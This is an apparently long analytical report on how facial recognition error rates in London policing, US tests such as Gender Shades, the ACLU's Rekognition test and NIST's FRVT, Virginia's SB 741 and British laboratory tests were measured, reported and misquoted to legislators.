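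Officers first compared the camera image with the watchlist photo. They rejected 16 matches as not credible and tried to stop the other 26 people, but lost four of them, usually in a crowd. Identity checks on the remaining 22 showed that eight had been matched correctly and 14 had not.

| Calculation | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 34 of 42 matches | 81% | Matches that no identity check confirmed |
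| 14 of 22 stops | 64% | Stops of the wrong person |
| 16 of 42 matches | 38% | Matches that officers rejected from the images alone |
| False alerts among all faces scanned | about 0.1% | Passers-by whom the software wrongly flagged |

The 0.1 percent is the police's figure, and the others are calculated from the study's counts. Fussey and Murray included the 38 percent because evaluators of similar trials in South Wales had defined a false positive as a match that officers reject. They declined to say which method was best, but they based their own conclusions on the 22 stops, the only cases in which anyone had established who the person was.

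The 81 percent is an upper limit. Fussey and Murray wrote that eight of the 42 matches, or 19 percent, were "verifiably correct", and they warned in a footnote that this did not mean the other 34 were wrong. Nobody had checked the identity of the 16 people whom officers rejected or the four who got away. If all 20 had been on the watchlist, only 33 percent of the matches would have been wrong, but this is unlikely because some mismatches, such as a difference in age or sex, are easy to see. If the officers were right about all 16, between 71 and 81 percent of the matches were wrong.

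The University of Essex's press release, *New report raises concerns over Met Police trials of live facial recognition* (2019), kept the caveat by stating that the researchers could say "with absolute confidence" that the technology was right in only eight matches. A day later, Davies (2019) reported for the American broadcaster ABC that 81 percent of flagged suspects "were innocent". In the trade magazine Police Professional, Thompson's *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* (2019) called the system "81 per cent inaccurate", dropping both the caveat and the fact that the figure was a share of matches. The Enfield Independent, a local newspaper, more carefully reported errors in "as much as 81 per cent of cases".

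David Davis, the MP who had restated the figure as "four out of five", wanted the police to suspend the trials until there had been a proper debate and new laws. According to Biometric Update, the chair of the force's staff association called the 81 percent figure absurd, but added that if it were true, the technology should be scrapped. The figure is not enough to decide that. Over six trials, the cameras led police to stop eight people they were looking for and 14 others. Whether that was worthwhile depends on how serious the eight cases were and how officers treated the 14.

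At the police's rate of 0.1 percent, a passer-by who was not on the watchlist had about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flagged. The chance that an alert was correct was probably between 19 and 29 percent. When officers looked at the images and decided to stop someone, they had the right person 36 percent of the time. Their review therefore helped, but it still let through more wrong matches than right ones, and Fussey and Murray called human judgment of the matches "extremely unreliable".

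### Seven false alerts at Oxford Circus

Big Brother Watch, a British civil liberties group that campaigns against facial recognition, has long published the share of alerts that were false. Big Brother Watch (2023) put that share at 85 percent for all the Metropolitan Police's deployments since 2016. The group accused the force of choosing a measure that made the cameras look more accurate than they were, and cited a deployment at Oxford Circus in February 2020. The cameras scanned 8,600 faces that day and raised eight alerts, seven of them false. Those seven were 0.08 percent of the faces scanned and 88 percent of the alerts. The deployment would have met the limit of 1 false alert per 1,000 people that the College of Policing later suggested.

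The example is fair, but the 85 percent figure was out of date when the group published it. Of the 150 false alerts behind it, 95 came from the 2017 Notting Hill Carnival, before the force switched to a better algorithm. For 2022 and the first months of 2023, the group's own table lists 16 correct alerts and three false ones, so 16 percent were false.

The table also counts as false all 38 alerts in the Essex trials that no identity check had confirmed. These apparently include the repeat alert for someone the software had already identified correctly. Big Brother Watch also complained that the police had sometimes recorded alerts as correct even though its observers had seen the people who triggered them walk on without being stopped.

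### Ten false alerts in three million faces

In October 2025, the Metropolitan Police published an annual report on its cameras. In the year to September 2025, the cameras scanned 3,147,436 faces and raised 2,077 alerts. The force counted ten of those alerts as false, which is 0.0003 percent of the faces scanned and 0.48 percent of the alerts.

By the force's count, 99.5 percent of alerts were now correct, so the critics' measure favored the police. False alerts had fallen from about 1 in 1,200 faces at Oxford Circus in 2020 to 1 in 315,000, while correct alerts had risen from 1 in 8,600 faces to about 1 in 1,500. The South West Londoner, a local news site, reported that the false share of alerts had fallen from 87.5 percent in 2020 to 0.56 percent in 2025. The improvement is real, but the 2020 figure is based on the eight alerts at Oxford Circus.

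The force's press release, *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), nevertheless used the per-face rate, "just 0.0003%". It gave the numbers of false alerts and arrests (962 arrests), but not the total number of alerts, so readers could not calculate what share of alerts were correct.

Big Brother Watch also changed its measure. Responding to the report, it objected that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest (Big Brother Watch, 2025). The counts support this, since the 962 arrests equal 46 percent of the alerts. But an alert can be correct without leading to an arrest, because the watchlists include people who must obey court orders, and officers may stop them just to check that they are complying. At the 2025 Notting Hill Carnival, police stopped 30 registered sex offenders and found three in breach of their conditions.

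The 99.5 percent also depends on what the police record as a false alert. In the College of Policing's terminology, an alert is "false" if the operator decides from the images that the two faces differ, and "confirmed false" if officers learn this by speaking to the person. Both count toward the false alert rate. Officers spoke to six of the ten people in the 2025 report. Correct alerts are likewise "true" if judged from the images, or "confirmed true" after a conversation.

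Fussey and Murray counted a match as correct only after an identity check. If every arrest followed a correct alert, between 46 and 99.5 percent of alerts in 2025 would be verified by that stricter standard. Even the lower figure is more than twice the 19 percent from the Essex trials.

### From the commissioner to the London Assembly

In 2026 the High Court ruled that the force's policy on live facial recognition complied with human rights law. In a statement on the ruling, *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, Commissioner Mark Rowley said that more than three million faces had passed the cameras in the previous year, with "just 12 false alerts". His total differs from the ten in the annual report because he was counting the calendar year 2025.

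On July 2, 2026, the London Assembly, the elected body that scrutinizes the city's mayor, voted 14 to 3 for a motion supporting the cameras. The motion, *Live Facial Recognition* (2026), described them as "increasingly incredibly accurate" and repeated Rowley's two numbers almost word for word. Neither text gave the total number of alerts, so members would have had to look up how often the police stop the right person, a figure that would have strengthened the motion.

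The Assembly also asked the mayor and the commissioner to write to every London borough council to "reassure them" about the technology. POST's 2026 briefing had also given MPs the per-face rate. By then, Davis's "four out of five" figure described a system seven years out of date.

### What ten errors can show about bias

Eight of the ten people whom the cameras wrongly flagged in the year to September 2025 were Black. The press release omitted this and stated that independent tests had found consistent performance across demographic groups. The annual report did include it, as the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* (2025) noted, but called the sample "very small" and any imbalance "not statistically significant". Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch told the BBC it was "disturbing" that 80 percent of the innocent people flagged were Black, a percentage that makes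 the sample sound larger than ten people.

Whether eight out of ten is surprising depends on what share of the people scanned were Black. If the share was 40 percent, which is well above the Black share of London's population, and everyone faced the same risk of a false alert, at least eight of the ten false alerts would fall on Black people only about 1.2 percent of the time. With a share of 50 percent, this would happen 5.5 percent of the time. The imbalance is therefore significant at the usual 5 percent level unless nearly half the people scanned were Black.

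The sentence the BBC quotes from the police report does not specify a comparison group. The force deletes the biometric data of passers-by who are not on the watchlist, so it cannot easily say how many of the three million were Black. It may instead have compared the ten with the people who triggered alerts. If about half of those people were Black, eight out of ten would not be significant. The choice of denominator would then have determined the finding on bias as well as the headline error rate.

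Ten errors also cannot show what caused an imbalance. The software may be worse at telling Black faces apart. But even if it is equally good with all faces, a Black passer-by has more chances of resembling someone on a watchlist that contains many Black people. If the police send their cameras to areas where many Black people live, more of the people at risk of a false alert will be Black. A higher threshold might help with the first problem, but the other two depend on whom the police look for and where.

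The size of the gap is uncertain too. If the crowd were 40 percent Black, the figures would mean a false alert for about 1 in 157,000 Black passers-by and 1 in 944,000 others, a sixfold difference between two very small risks. But with only ten cases, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of false alerts involving Black people runs from 44 to 97 percent. At ten errors a year, the force would need three years of data to meet the Rule of 30 even for the overall rate.

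### Half a million faces at railway stations

In February 2026, British Transport Police, which polices the railways, began its own trial at London stations. It used software from NEC, which also supplies the Metropolitan Police, and set the threshold at 0.64, as the Metropolitan Police usually does.

British Transport Police assured passengers in its FAQ that, in the Metropolitan Police's experience, "approximately 1 in 230,000 recognitions" had been incorrect. That must be a rate per face scanned, because about 1 in 208 of the Metropolitan Police's matches was wrong in the year to September 2025. Most readers would take a "recognition" to be a match, and would therefore underestimate the share of matches that were wrong by a factor of about a thousand.

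By June, the cameras had scanned over 330,000 faces and raised one alert, which was false, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). The error rate was 0.0003 percent of faces scanned, the same as the Metropolitan Police's, but precision was zero because the only alert was wrong. In August, the railway force said that no alert had led to a confirmed match, in a statement quoted in Jaffer's *'Orwellian mass surveillance'* (2026). *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reported that the total had passed 500,000 faces by the end of the first six months, still with only one false match and no arrests resulting directly from facial recognition.

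Big Brother Watch had described almost this situation in 2023. It imagined a deployment with 100,000 faces, 17 false alerts and no correct ones, and pointed out that the police could still report an error rate of 0.017 percent.

In *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*, the Metropolitan Police reported that over 470,000 people had passed its cameras in six months during a trial in Croydon, south London, with one false alert and more than 170 arrests.

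| | Faces scanned | Correct alerts | False alerts | False alerts per face | Share of alerts that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Circus, February 2020 | 8,600 | 1 | 7 | 1 in 1,200 | 88% |
| Metropolitan Police, year to September 2025 | 3,147,436 | 2,067 | 10 | 1 in 315,000 | 0.5% |
| Croydon trial | over 470,000 | at least 170, judging by arrests | 1 | 1 in 470,000 | under 1% |
| Railway stations, first six months | over 500,000 | 0 | 1 | 1 in 500,000 | 100% |

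The railway trial's precision of zero is based on a single alert, so it could only have been 0 or 100 percent. It is more informative that the system produced no correct alerts among half a million faces. A likely reason is that the watchlist contained only people of interest to British Transport Police, and only photos from that force's own custody records. During the deployments, officers arrested four people who were wanted by other forces and whose photos would not normally have been on the watchlist.

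The railway force instead told Jaffer that it had set a "deliberately high threshold to prioritise accuracy". The threshold sets how alike two faces must look, but Jaffer described it as high "in terms of the offenders it's being used to find", as if it set how serious a crime must be. The threshold is a poor explanation anyway, because the Metropolitan Police typically uses the same one and received more than 2,000 alerts in a year.

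Fraser Sampson, a former biometrics and surveillance camera commissioner, argued that the police should judge a facial recognition system by whether it catches people. Carter (2026), who quoted him in *Fraser Sampson questions British Transport Police Facial Recognition In London trial*, put the cost of the 18 deployments at £320,786. British Transport Police has nevertheless extended the trial by four months and into Underground stations.

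It is unclear from the results so far whether wanted people stayed away or the cameras missed them. In Mansfield's street test, the software recognized people on 79 percent of their passes at the same threshold. If it worked as well in stations, it would have missed two watchlisted passers-by in a row only about 4 percent of the time, which would mean that hardly anyone on the list walked past. But station crowds and lighting may make recognition harder than it was in the street test. The force could find out by testing the cameras on its own staff.

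## US facial recognition tests in Congress and in Virginia law, 2018 to 2026

London's police use live cameras, but American police more often use retrospective facial recognition, which searches a database of mugshots for the face in a security-camera image or another photo. Error rates for retrospective use are calculated per search rather than per passer-by, and they depend heavily on whether the wanted person is in the database.

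### Gender Shades and its 35 percent

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested whether commercial software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ could tell men from women. The test used official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. The table gives the share of faces whose gender each product got wrong.

| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
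|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

The study argued against relying on headline accuracy figures. A company could have advertised any of these products as about 90 percent accurate, and the study described the "obfuscating nature of single performance metrics". Its own highest error rate, rounded to 35 percent, then became a headline number.

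Their table also swaps two labels. It uses "positive predictive value", the statistical name for precision, for the share of each group that the software classified correctly, and "true positive rate" for precision. IBM's software classified about 177 of 271 darker-skinned women correctly and called the other 34.7 percent men. It also mistook about 38 of 318 darker-skinned men for women. Of the roughly 215 darker-skinned people it called female, 177 were women, which gives a precision of 82.3 percent. The table lists that figure in its true positive row.

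In this test, the three products classified faces by gender and did not have to recognize anybody. A gender classifier chooses between two answers, so a coin toss would be wrong half the time, while a police search has to pick one person from thousands or millions. The 35 percent error rate therefore cannot be used to work out how often a search for a Black woman would turn up the wrong person. Buolamwini and Gebru left identification to future work, although they cited a 2012 study in which recognition systems used by American police were less accurate for women, Black people and young adults.

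A New York Times headline of February 2018, "Facial Recognition Is Accurate, if You're a White Guy", dropped the distinction between facial analysis and facial recognition. A year later, after a follow-up study reported similar gaps in Amazon's gender classifier, Wood (2019) objected on the company's behalf in *Thoughts on recent research paper and associated article on Amazon Rekognition* that the two are "two separate tools". He was right that the figures did not measure recognition errors. But that was not evidence that Amazon's recognition tool worked equally well for everyone, which only a test of recognition could show.

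### The ACLU's search for members of Congress

In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) loaded 25,000 arrest photos into Rekognition, Amazon's facial recognition service, and searched them for every member of the House and Senate. The test cost $12.33. The software wrongly matched 28 members with people who had been arrested, according to *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*.

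Rekognition falsely matched 28 of the 535 members of Congress, a false positive rate of 5.2 percent per search. This rate applies to a database of 25,000 photos and would be higher for a larger one. Because the test counted every match with an arrest photo as an error, it could not measure how often Rekognition finds a person who is in the database.

The ACLU also reported that nearly 40 percent of the false matches were of people of color, who made up 20 percent of Congress. That is 11 of the 28, which gives false positive rates of about 10 percent for members of color and 4 percent for white members. If all members had faced the same risk, an imbalance this large would have occurred by chance only about 1.5 percent of the time. The evidence of a racial disparity was therefore stronger than one might expect from 28 errors, at least at this threshold.

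Amazon disputed the test's confidence threshold. The ACLU wrote in its article that it had used the "default match settings" but didn't give the number, which was 80 percent. An Amazon spokesperson told Route Fifty, in *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018), that 80 percent was acceptable for photos of hot dogs and chairs, but that the company advised police to use at least 95 percent. Wood, then a general manager at Amazon's cloud business, recommended 99 percent for public safety in a blog post the same week, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre excerpted in *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (2018). He wrote that Amazon had repeated the test with a database 30 times larger and that the misidentification rate had "dropped to zero".

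That zero counts only false matches, not the people the software would miss at the stricter threshold. If Amazon searched for the same 535 members, then by the Rule of 3 the true rate could still have been as high as about 0.6 percent, or one false match in every 180 searches. "99 percent confidence" is also a similarity score, not the chance that a match is right.

The ACLU replied that Amazon set one default for all its customers and never asked what they were using the software for. It pointed out that Amazon's website showed an 80 percent setting in an example of verifying users by their faces. It argued that if the default was unsuitable for police, Amazon had admitted that its product was "dangerous out of the box".

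Both sides had a point, but the relevant setting was the one police used. The ACLU compared its test to searches of mugshots with Rekognition by a sheriff's department in Oregon. In January 2019 that department told the news site Gizmodo that it did not use a confidence threshold, so the recommended one gave no protection there. Its officers saw the most similar faces however weak the resemblance, which means the ACLU's test, if anything, understated the false matches this customer would see.

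The 28 people falsely matched were members of Congress, and five of them responded on the day of publication, according to the ACLU. Representatives Jimmy Gomez and John Lewis wrote to Amazon's chief executive to demand a meeting, and three others sent questions about sales to police. In January 2020, Gomez entered the ACLU's article into the official record of the House hearing where Romine testified for NIST. The copy in the record includes the 28 false matches and the word "default", but not the 80 percent threshold or Amazon's objection to it.

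### NIST's 189 algorithms

By the time of that hearing, Congress had much better evidence. In December 2019 Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka of NIST published *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3: Demographic Effects*. They tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on about 18 million photos of more than 8 million people. The photos came from American mugshots, visa and immigration benefit applications, and border crossings.

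NIST tested software on two tasks. In one-to-one matching, or verification, the software compares two photos and decides whether they show the same person, as when someone unlocks a phone or passes through a passport gate. Police searches use one-to-many matching, or identification, in which the software searches a database for a face.

The consequences of an error differ too. A false positive in verification lets a stranger pass as the owner of a phone or passport, which harms the owner or whoever runs the passport gate, while a false positive in a police search can make an innocent person a suspect.

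For one-to-one matching, false positives were often 10 to 100 times as common for some groups as for others, depending on the algorithm. In the photos from immigration applications, false positive rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for Eastern Europeans, though several algorithms developed in China had low rates for East Asian faces. In the American mugshots, Native Americans had the highest rates. Women had more false positives than men. False negatives differed much less between groups, usually by less than a factor of three.

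NIST compared demographic groups in identification (one-to-many matching) using only mugshots, and found more false positives for Black women. Differences seen in verification (one-to-one matching) usually, but not always, appeared in identification too. In some of the most accurate identification algorithms, the differences in false positives were "undetectable".

Neither "100 times" nor "undetectable" describes facial recognition as a whole. Grother warned in NIST's announcement that it was "usually incorrect to make statements across algorithms", but added that most of those tested showed demographic differences.

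A ratio also leaves out the rates behind it. If an algorithm wrongly accepts 1 in 10 million pairs of strangers from one group and 1 in 100,000 from another, the ratio is 100, and both errors are rare. With rates of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, the ratio is still 100, but the second group gets very little protection. An "undetectable" difference may still exist. The mugshots that NIST used are also far clearer than the security-camera images that police often use.

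### The largest ratio and the best algorithms in the House

The Washington Post reported on the day of publication that Asian and African American people were "up to 100 times more likely to be misidentified than white men", depending on the algorithm and the type of search. Campaigners have often repeated the figure without that qualification. Readers could then conclude that a Black suspect in a police search is a hundred times as likely to be misidentified as a white suspect. However, NIST had found the hundredfold differences in one-to-one matching, which police do not use to search for suspects.

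Supporters of the technology quoted the other end of the range. In January 2020, Michael McLaughlin and Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, emphasized in *The Critics Were Wrong* that the most accurate identification algorithms had undetectable differences between demographic groups. Their subtitle was "The Best Facial Recognition Algorithms Are Neither Racist Nor Sexist". The word "best" is an important caveat, because a police department that buys an average product, or doesn't update a good one, doesn't benefit from the best algorithms.

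The House received both readings. On January 15, 2020, ITIF and the Security Industry Association, a trade group for security companies, testified alongside NIST and the AI Now Institute, a research center critical of the industry, according to the association's announcement, *SIA Testimony on Facial Recognition Technology* (2020). Representative Ayanna Pressley added an ACLU letter to the record. Carolyn Maloney, who chaired the committee, concluded that the technology was "just not ready for prime time", according to MeriTalk's *House Hearing Shows Bipartisan Support for Facial Recognition Rules*. Three weeks later, an ITIF article was entered into the record of another hearing, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *About Face* (2020).

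Maloney drew a conclusion about facial recognition as a whole, although NIST's results varied by algorithm. To learn about a particular agency, a member would have had to ask which algorithm and version it used, for which task and at what threshold. Large gaps remain. NIST explains its demographics leaderboard with an example of a 200-fold difference between East Asian and European women, twice the ratio that drew attention in 2019.

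Congress passed no general law on police use of facial recognition. Virginia's legislature did, and it tried to limit police to good algorithms.

### Ninety-eight percent true positives

In 2021 Virginia barred local and campus police from buying or using facial recognition unless a statute expressly permitted it. SB 741, the Virginia General Assembly's *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses* (2022), gave that permission for 14 purposes, such as identifying suspects, missing persons and the dead. It prohibited police from using the technology to track people in real time and from citing a match as probable cause in a warrant application.

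The law also set a technical standard. NIST must have evaluated the algorithm in its Face Recognition Vendor Test, and the algorithm must have shown:

- a true positive rate of at least 98 percent in "one or more datasets" from a NIST report that are relevant to the intended use, and
- "minimal performance variations across demographics associated with race, skin tone, ethnicity, or gender".

LegiScan's legislation-tracking page *VA SB741* (2022) shows that the House of Delegates defeated the bill by 46 votes to 53 on March 3, 2022, reconsidered it the same day, and passed it by 54 to 42 on March 9. In April the House tied 49 to 49 on the governor's amendments, then accepted them by 50 to 46.

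A true positive rate of 98 percent means little without the settings used to measure it, and the law doesn't specify any. It sets no match threshold, and any algorithm can catch more real matches if the threshold is lowered. Vendors could reach 98 percent this way because the law also sets no maximum false positive rate. It doesn't limit the length of the candidate list either, which is the set of similar faces that the software returns for an examiner to review. An algorithm that ranks the right person first in 90 percent of searches might rank that person in the top 50 in 98 percent.

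Virginia's numeric limit also applies to the wrong error, if the aim was to address what NIST had found in 2019. A minimum rate of true positives limits false negatives, which had usually differed by less than a factor of three between groups. False positives, the errors that make suspects of innocent people, had often differed by a factor of 10 to 100, but the law covers them only with the word "minimal".

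Most people who looked up the bill would have thought that an algorithm needed at least 98 percent true positives "across all demographic groups", as the official summary reproduced by LegiScan says. The law's numerical test applies only to the overall rate. Suppose that 90 percent of the people in a NIST dataset belong to one group, and that an algorithm has a true positive rate of 99 percent for that group and 90 percent for everyone else. Its overall rate is 98.1 percent, so it would pass the law's numerical test but fail the summary's by eight percentage points. The state could still reject it, but only if officials decided that the nine-point gap between the groups was more than "minimal" variation.

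The summary may describe an earlier draft. The Virginia General Assembly's committee papers show that a House committee's version from February 2022 already contained the wording about "one or more datasets". Nobody corrected the summary afterward. Four years later, the Virginia Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council's *2026 Legislative Update*, a training document for prosecutors and police officers, repeated the claim that the law required 98 percent "across all demographic groups". Most caveats in this field disappear because someone shortens a text, but here the shorter text included a protection for minorities that the statute did not.

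### The list of approved algorithms

Virginia's purchasing division had to turn the standard into a list of products. It set out its rules in the Virginia Department of General Services' *DPS Directive* (2025), which the division sent to police chiefs and sheriffs that June. To be listed, an algorithm needs 98 percent true positives in at least five of NIST's one-to-one datasets or at least three of its one-to-many datasets.

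This is stricter than the law in one way, since a good result on one dataset is no longer enough. But an algorithm can qualify on verification alone, although nearly all the uses the law permits involve identifying someone. Errors that are rare in one comparison add up in a search. If a threshold lets through 1 in 100,000 pairs of strangers, a simple search of a million photos at that threshold will return about ten wrong people. Many algorithms do better than this in searches, but only a one-to-many test can show which ones do.

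The directive repeats the requirement of "minimal performance variations" without giving a number or naming a measure. A vendor whose algorithm narrowly failed could not tell from the directive what to improve, nor could a defendant's lawyer tell what standard an algorithm had met when it passed.

The heading of the list refers to one-to-many results at "R=1, T=0". In NIST's notation, R is the number of candidates that count and T is the threshold. With R at 1, a search succeeds only if the right person comes first. This settles the length of the candidate list, which the law had not specified. With T at 0, there is effectively no threshold, so the software always returns the most similar face it finds. If the person in the photo isn't in the database, that face belongs to someone else, so the false positive rate for such searches is 100 percent.

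NIST publishes figures for this setting because investigators work this way, with an examiner reviewing every candidate. The figures are a fair measure of how well an algorithm ranks faces, but they don't give the share of top candidates who are the right person. The next table shows the difference for 1,000 searches with an algorithm that exactly meets the 98 percent standard.

| People searched for who are in the database | Right top candidates | Wrong top candidates | Precision |
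|---|---|---|---|
| 900 of 1,000 | 882 | 118 | 88% |
| 500 of 1,000 | 490 | 510 | 49% |
| 200 of 1,000 | 196 | 804 | 20% |

The base rate here is the share of people police search for who have a photo on file. It will be high for a department that mostly looks for repeat offenders and low for one that looks for first-time shoplifters. An officer who took an approved algorithm's "98 percent" as the chance that the top candidate was the culprit could be very wrong, even if the software performed exactly as it had in NIST's tests.

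The Department of General Services passed on some caveats. It told police that fair results also depend on trained examiners' skill and sound investigative practice, and that police must ask the vendor whether they have the same algorithm that met the standard. That check matters because NIST's scores apply only to the version tested, and software changes. The Virginia State Police used a Rank One Computing algorithm that updated automatically during maintenance, and their annual reports list version 014 for 2022 and version 015 for 2024.

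Approval of an algorithm also doesn't cover the threshold at which police run it. The list includes two algorithms from Corsight. A different Corsight product exceeded a British limit on false positives at a threshold of 50.

### For and against a minimum score

The industry welcomed the standard. In *Virginia's New Rules for Facial Recognition and What They Mean* (2022), the Security Industry Association pointed out that Virginia would be the first state to require a NIST evaluation, which "many deem essential to ensuring use of the highest-quality technology". There is a good case for such a rule, because NIST sells no algorithms and tests them all on the same photos, so a vendor cannot rely on its own favorable test. Small police departments cannot test software themselves. A purchasing official can also check a number, even an incomplete one, far more easily than a requirement that software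 be "accurate".

The ACLU had rejected the premise in 2018, during its argument with Amazon. In the statement the ACLU published the day its test came out, Jacob Snow, one of its lawyers, said that changing the threshold "doesn't change the danger" and might even increase it. He was concerned that governments would use the software to follow protesters and immigrants, which they can do more effectively if it is accurate. A minimum score cannot address that concern, but Virginia's law addressed part of it by banning real-time tracking whatever the algorithm's accuracy.

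The ban on citing a match as probable cause probably protects innocent people more than the 98 percent requirement does. It applies to every wrong match, including those caused by a blurred photo or a suspect who isn't in the database. Nobody can predict from NIST's tables how many such matches there will be.

Washington State's 2020 law instead requires an agency that wants to use facial recognition to publish a report that includes the system's rate of false matches and explains how the agency will deal with independently measured error rates above 1 percent. Vendors must let outsiders test their software for unfair differences between groups. The law at least mentions false matches, which can lead to wrongful arrests, but it doesn't specify whether the 1 percent is per search or per comparison. One false match per 100 searches would be a good result for most police departments, while one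 per 100 comparisons would mean 10,000 false matches in a single search of a million photos.

### A review with nothing to review

Virginia's legislators included a plan in SB 741 to find out how their standard worked in practice. Police departments had to publish yearly figures on their searches, and the state's Department of Criminal Justice Services was to analyze them by November 2025 and make recommendations on race, skin tone, ethnicity and gender, and on the accuracy of identification in different groups.

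In the resulting report, *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies* (2025), the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services made no recommendations because no police department had reported using facial recognition in 2023 or 2024.

It did send a survey to 199 local and campus police departments to ask why, and got 154 usable answers. Three departments said they had used the technology. Two had withheld their figures to protect ongoing investigations, which the law allows, and one hadn't known it had to report. The other 151 said they had not used it. Most of these had never considered it, usually because they lacked money or staff or had not thought of it. Only eight answers mentioned difficulty complying with the state's model policy or its reporting guide, so the rules do not seem to have been the main obstacle. The survey gives no information about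 the other 45 departments.

The state police had the software but did not use it either. They reported no searches from 2022 to 2024 and gave up their system in March 2024. The Virginia State Police's *Facial Recognition Technology Annual Report 2025* (2026) again lists zero searches and states that there was no demographic information to collect.

More use would not have solved the problem, because the law required the wrong figures. Departments had to publish how many searches they ran, how many produced candidates, how many led to an investigative lead, and how many cases they closed as a result, but not how many leads pointed to the wrong person. They had to report the demographics of the people they searched for, but not of the people the software wrongly suggested. Even with complete reports from every department, the reviewers could not have calculated precision or subgroup errors,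 which they needed to judge accuracy "across different demographic groups", as the legislature had asked.

The 98 percent standard lasted four years. SB 741 was set to expire on July 1, 2026, and the list of that year's new laws from the Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council includes no replacement. The Code of Virginia's section on campus police, *Facial recognition technology; approval; penalty*, has returned to its 2021 wording, which forbids them to buy or use facial recognition unless a statute expressly allows it. SB 741 had changed the section on local police in the same way, so its expiry should have restored the ban there too.

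## British laboratory tests and what Parliament was told, 2023 to 2026

Virginia tried to pick good software by its scores in NIST's general tests. In Britain, the police and the Home Office (the interior ministry) paid the National Physical Laboratory to test the specific products that officers use or plan to use. The laboratory reported on four of them between 2023 and 2026, using largely the same volunteers' faces each time. Most of what Parliament heard came from the first report.

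### The people behind "no significant difference"

For his report on NEC's live facial recognition system, Mansfield sent volunteers past police cameras on five days in the summer of 2022. Staff scanned a barcode on each volunteer's badge after every pass, so he knew whom the software should have recognized. He used a far longer list of custody photos than any London watchlist, because a short list would have produced too few errors to compare groups.

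Mansfield found a significant racial imbalance in false matches at a threshold of 0.56, but not at 0.6, the software's default. Everyone falsely matched at 0.6 was Asian or Black, but there were so few of them that the breakdown changed with the settings for detecting faces. The software falsely matched four Black and two Asian volunteers under stricter settings, and three Black and four Asian volunteers when Mansfield relaxed them.

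All seven were also between 21 and 30, an age group that made only 26 percent of the passes. If everyone had run the same risk, any one of the four age groups would account for all seven in only about one test in 4,000. Chance is a poor explanation, even for a pattern noticed only afterward. Mansfield nevertheless listed age, with gender and ethnicity, among the characteristics for which false positives at 0.6 were equitable.

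The finding on missed matches was also borderline. The software recognized Black women on 83 percent of their passes and everyone else on 90 percent. The p-value for that gap was 0.051, just above the conventional 0.05 limit for statistical significance.

### Mansfield's evidence to MPs

Mansfield explained the results to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on May 24, 2023 (*Oral evidence*, 2023). When the MP Graham Stringer asked if he could reassure the committee that the police system was not biased, Mansfield answered that the recognition rates were "not inconsistent with the hypothesis that there was no difference". He said the rate was highest for Asian women and lowest for Black women, and added, "You could never show that there is no bias."

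Mansfield had just begun to explain false positives and the threshold when the chair asked him to be briefer. He then said that the system showed a bias against Black people at low thresholds, which he believed the Metropolitan Police did not use. He did not mention that everyone the software had falsely matched at a threshold of 0.6 was Asian or Black. He still gave MPs a fuller account than anyone who later cited his work in Parliament did.

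He told the committee that in retrospective searches the system had been 100 percent accurate, with no errors for any group, "not showing any bias at all". In that test, every volunteer had a photo in the database, and the software always ranked it first. The result was easy to misread because the test used no threshold, so it did not measure how often the software would suggest a stranger when the right person was absent.

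The result also applied only to NEC's software. Lindsey Chiswick, the Metropolitan Police's director of intelligence, had told the MPs minutes earlier that her force ran retrospective searches through the Police National Database. That database used Cognitec's software, which the laboratory had not yet reported on.

The MP Dawn Butler asked Chiswick if it was correct that 81 percent of the people flagged in the London trials "were in fact innocent", a figure that was by then four years old. Chiswick replied that she did not recognize the figure and that the force's six most recent deployments had produced four correct alerts and no false ones. She took this as evidence of precision, but even if half of all alerts were wrong, four in a row would all be correct about 6 percent of the time.

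### "Tested definitively"

*Criminal Justice Bill* (2024), a letter from the policing minister Chris Philp to the MP Jess Phillips, corrected figures he had given MPs two weeks before. He had told them that two deployments in Croydon had produced 17 alerts, all correct and all followed by an arrest. The actual figures were 30 alerts, one of them false, and 15 arrests. He gave the laboratory's false positive rate as between 1 in 6,000 and 1 in 60,000, depending on the settings and the size of the watchlist. He also wrote that the Court of Appeal had set no specific level of accuracy in *Bridges*, its 2020 ruling on South Wales Police's cameras.

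Nine months later Philp, now in opposition, left out most of these caveats when MPs debated live facial recognition on November 13, 2024. Computer Weekly's *MPs hold first ever debate on live facial recognition* described it as their first open debate on the subject, eight years after the police began using the cameras. Philp told MPs that the laboratory had tested the software "definitively", according to the transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Facial Recognition* (2024). He read out the finding of "no statistically significant difference" at the police's settings, then restated it as "there is not any racial bias at the settings used". He still specified the settings, but he treated a failure to detect a difference as proof that none existed.

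He was more wrong about the error rates. He now thought that *Bridges* had set a limit of one false positive in 1,000, and he said this meant the police would be wrong about only one in every 1,000 people they stopped. The limit comes from the College of Policing, and it is one false positive per 1,000 people who walk past the camera, not per 1,000 people stopped.

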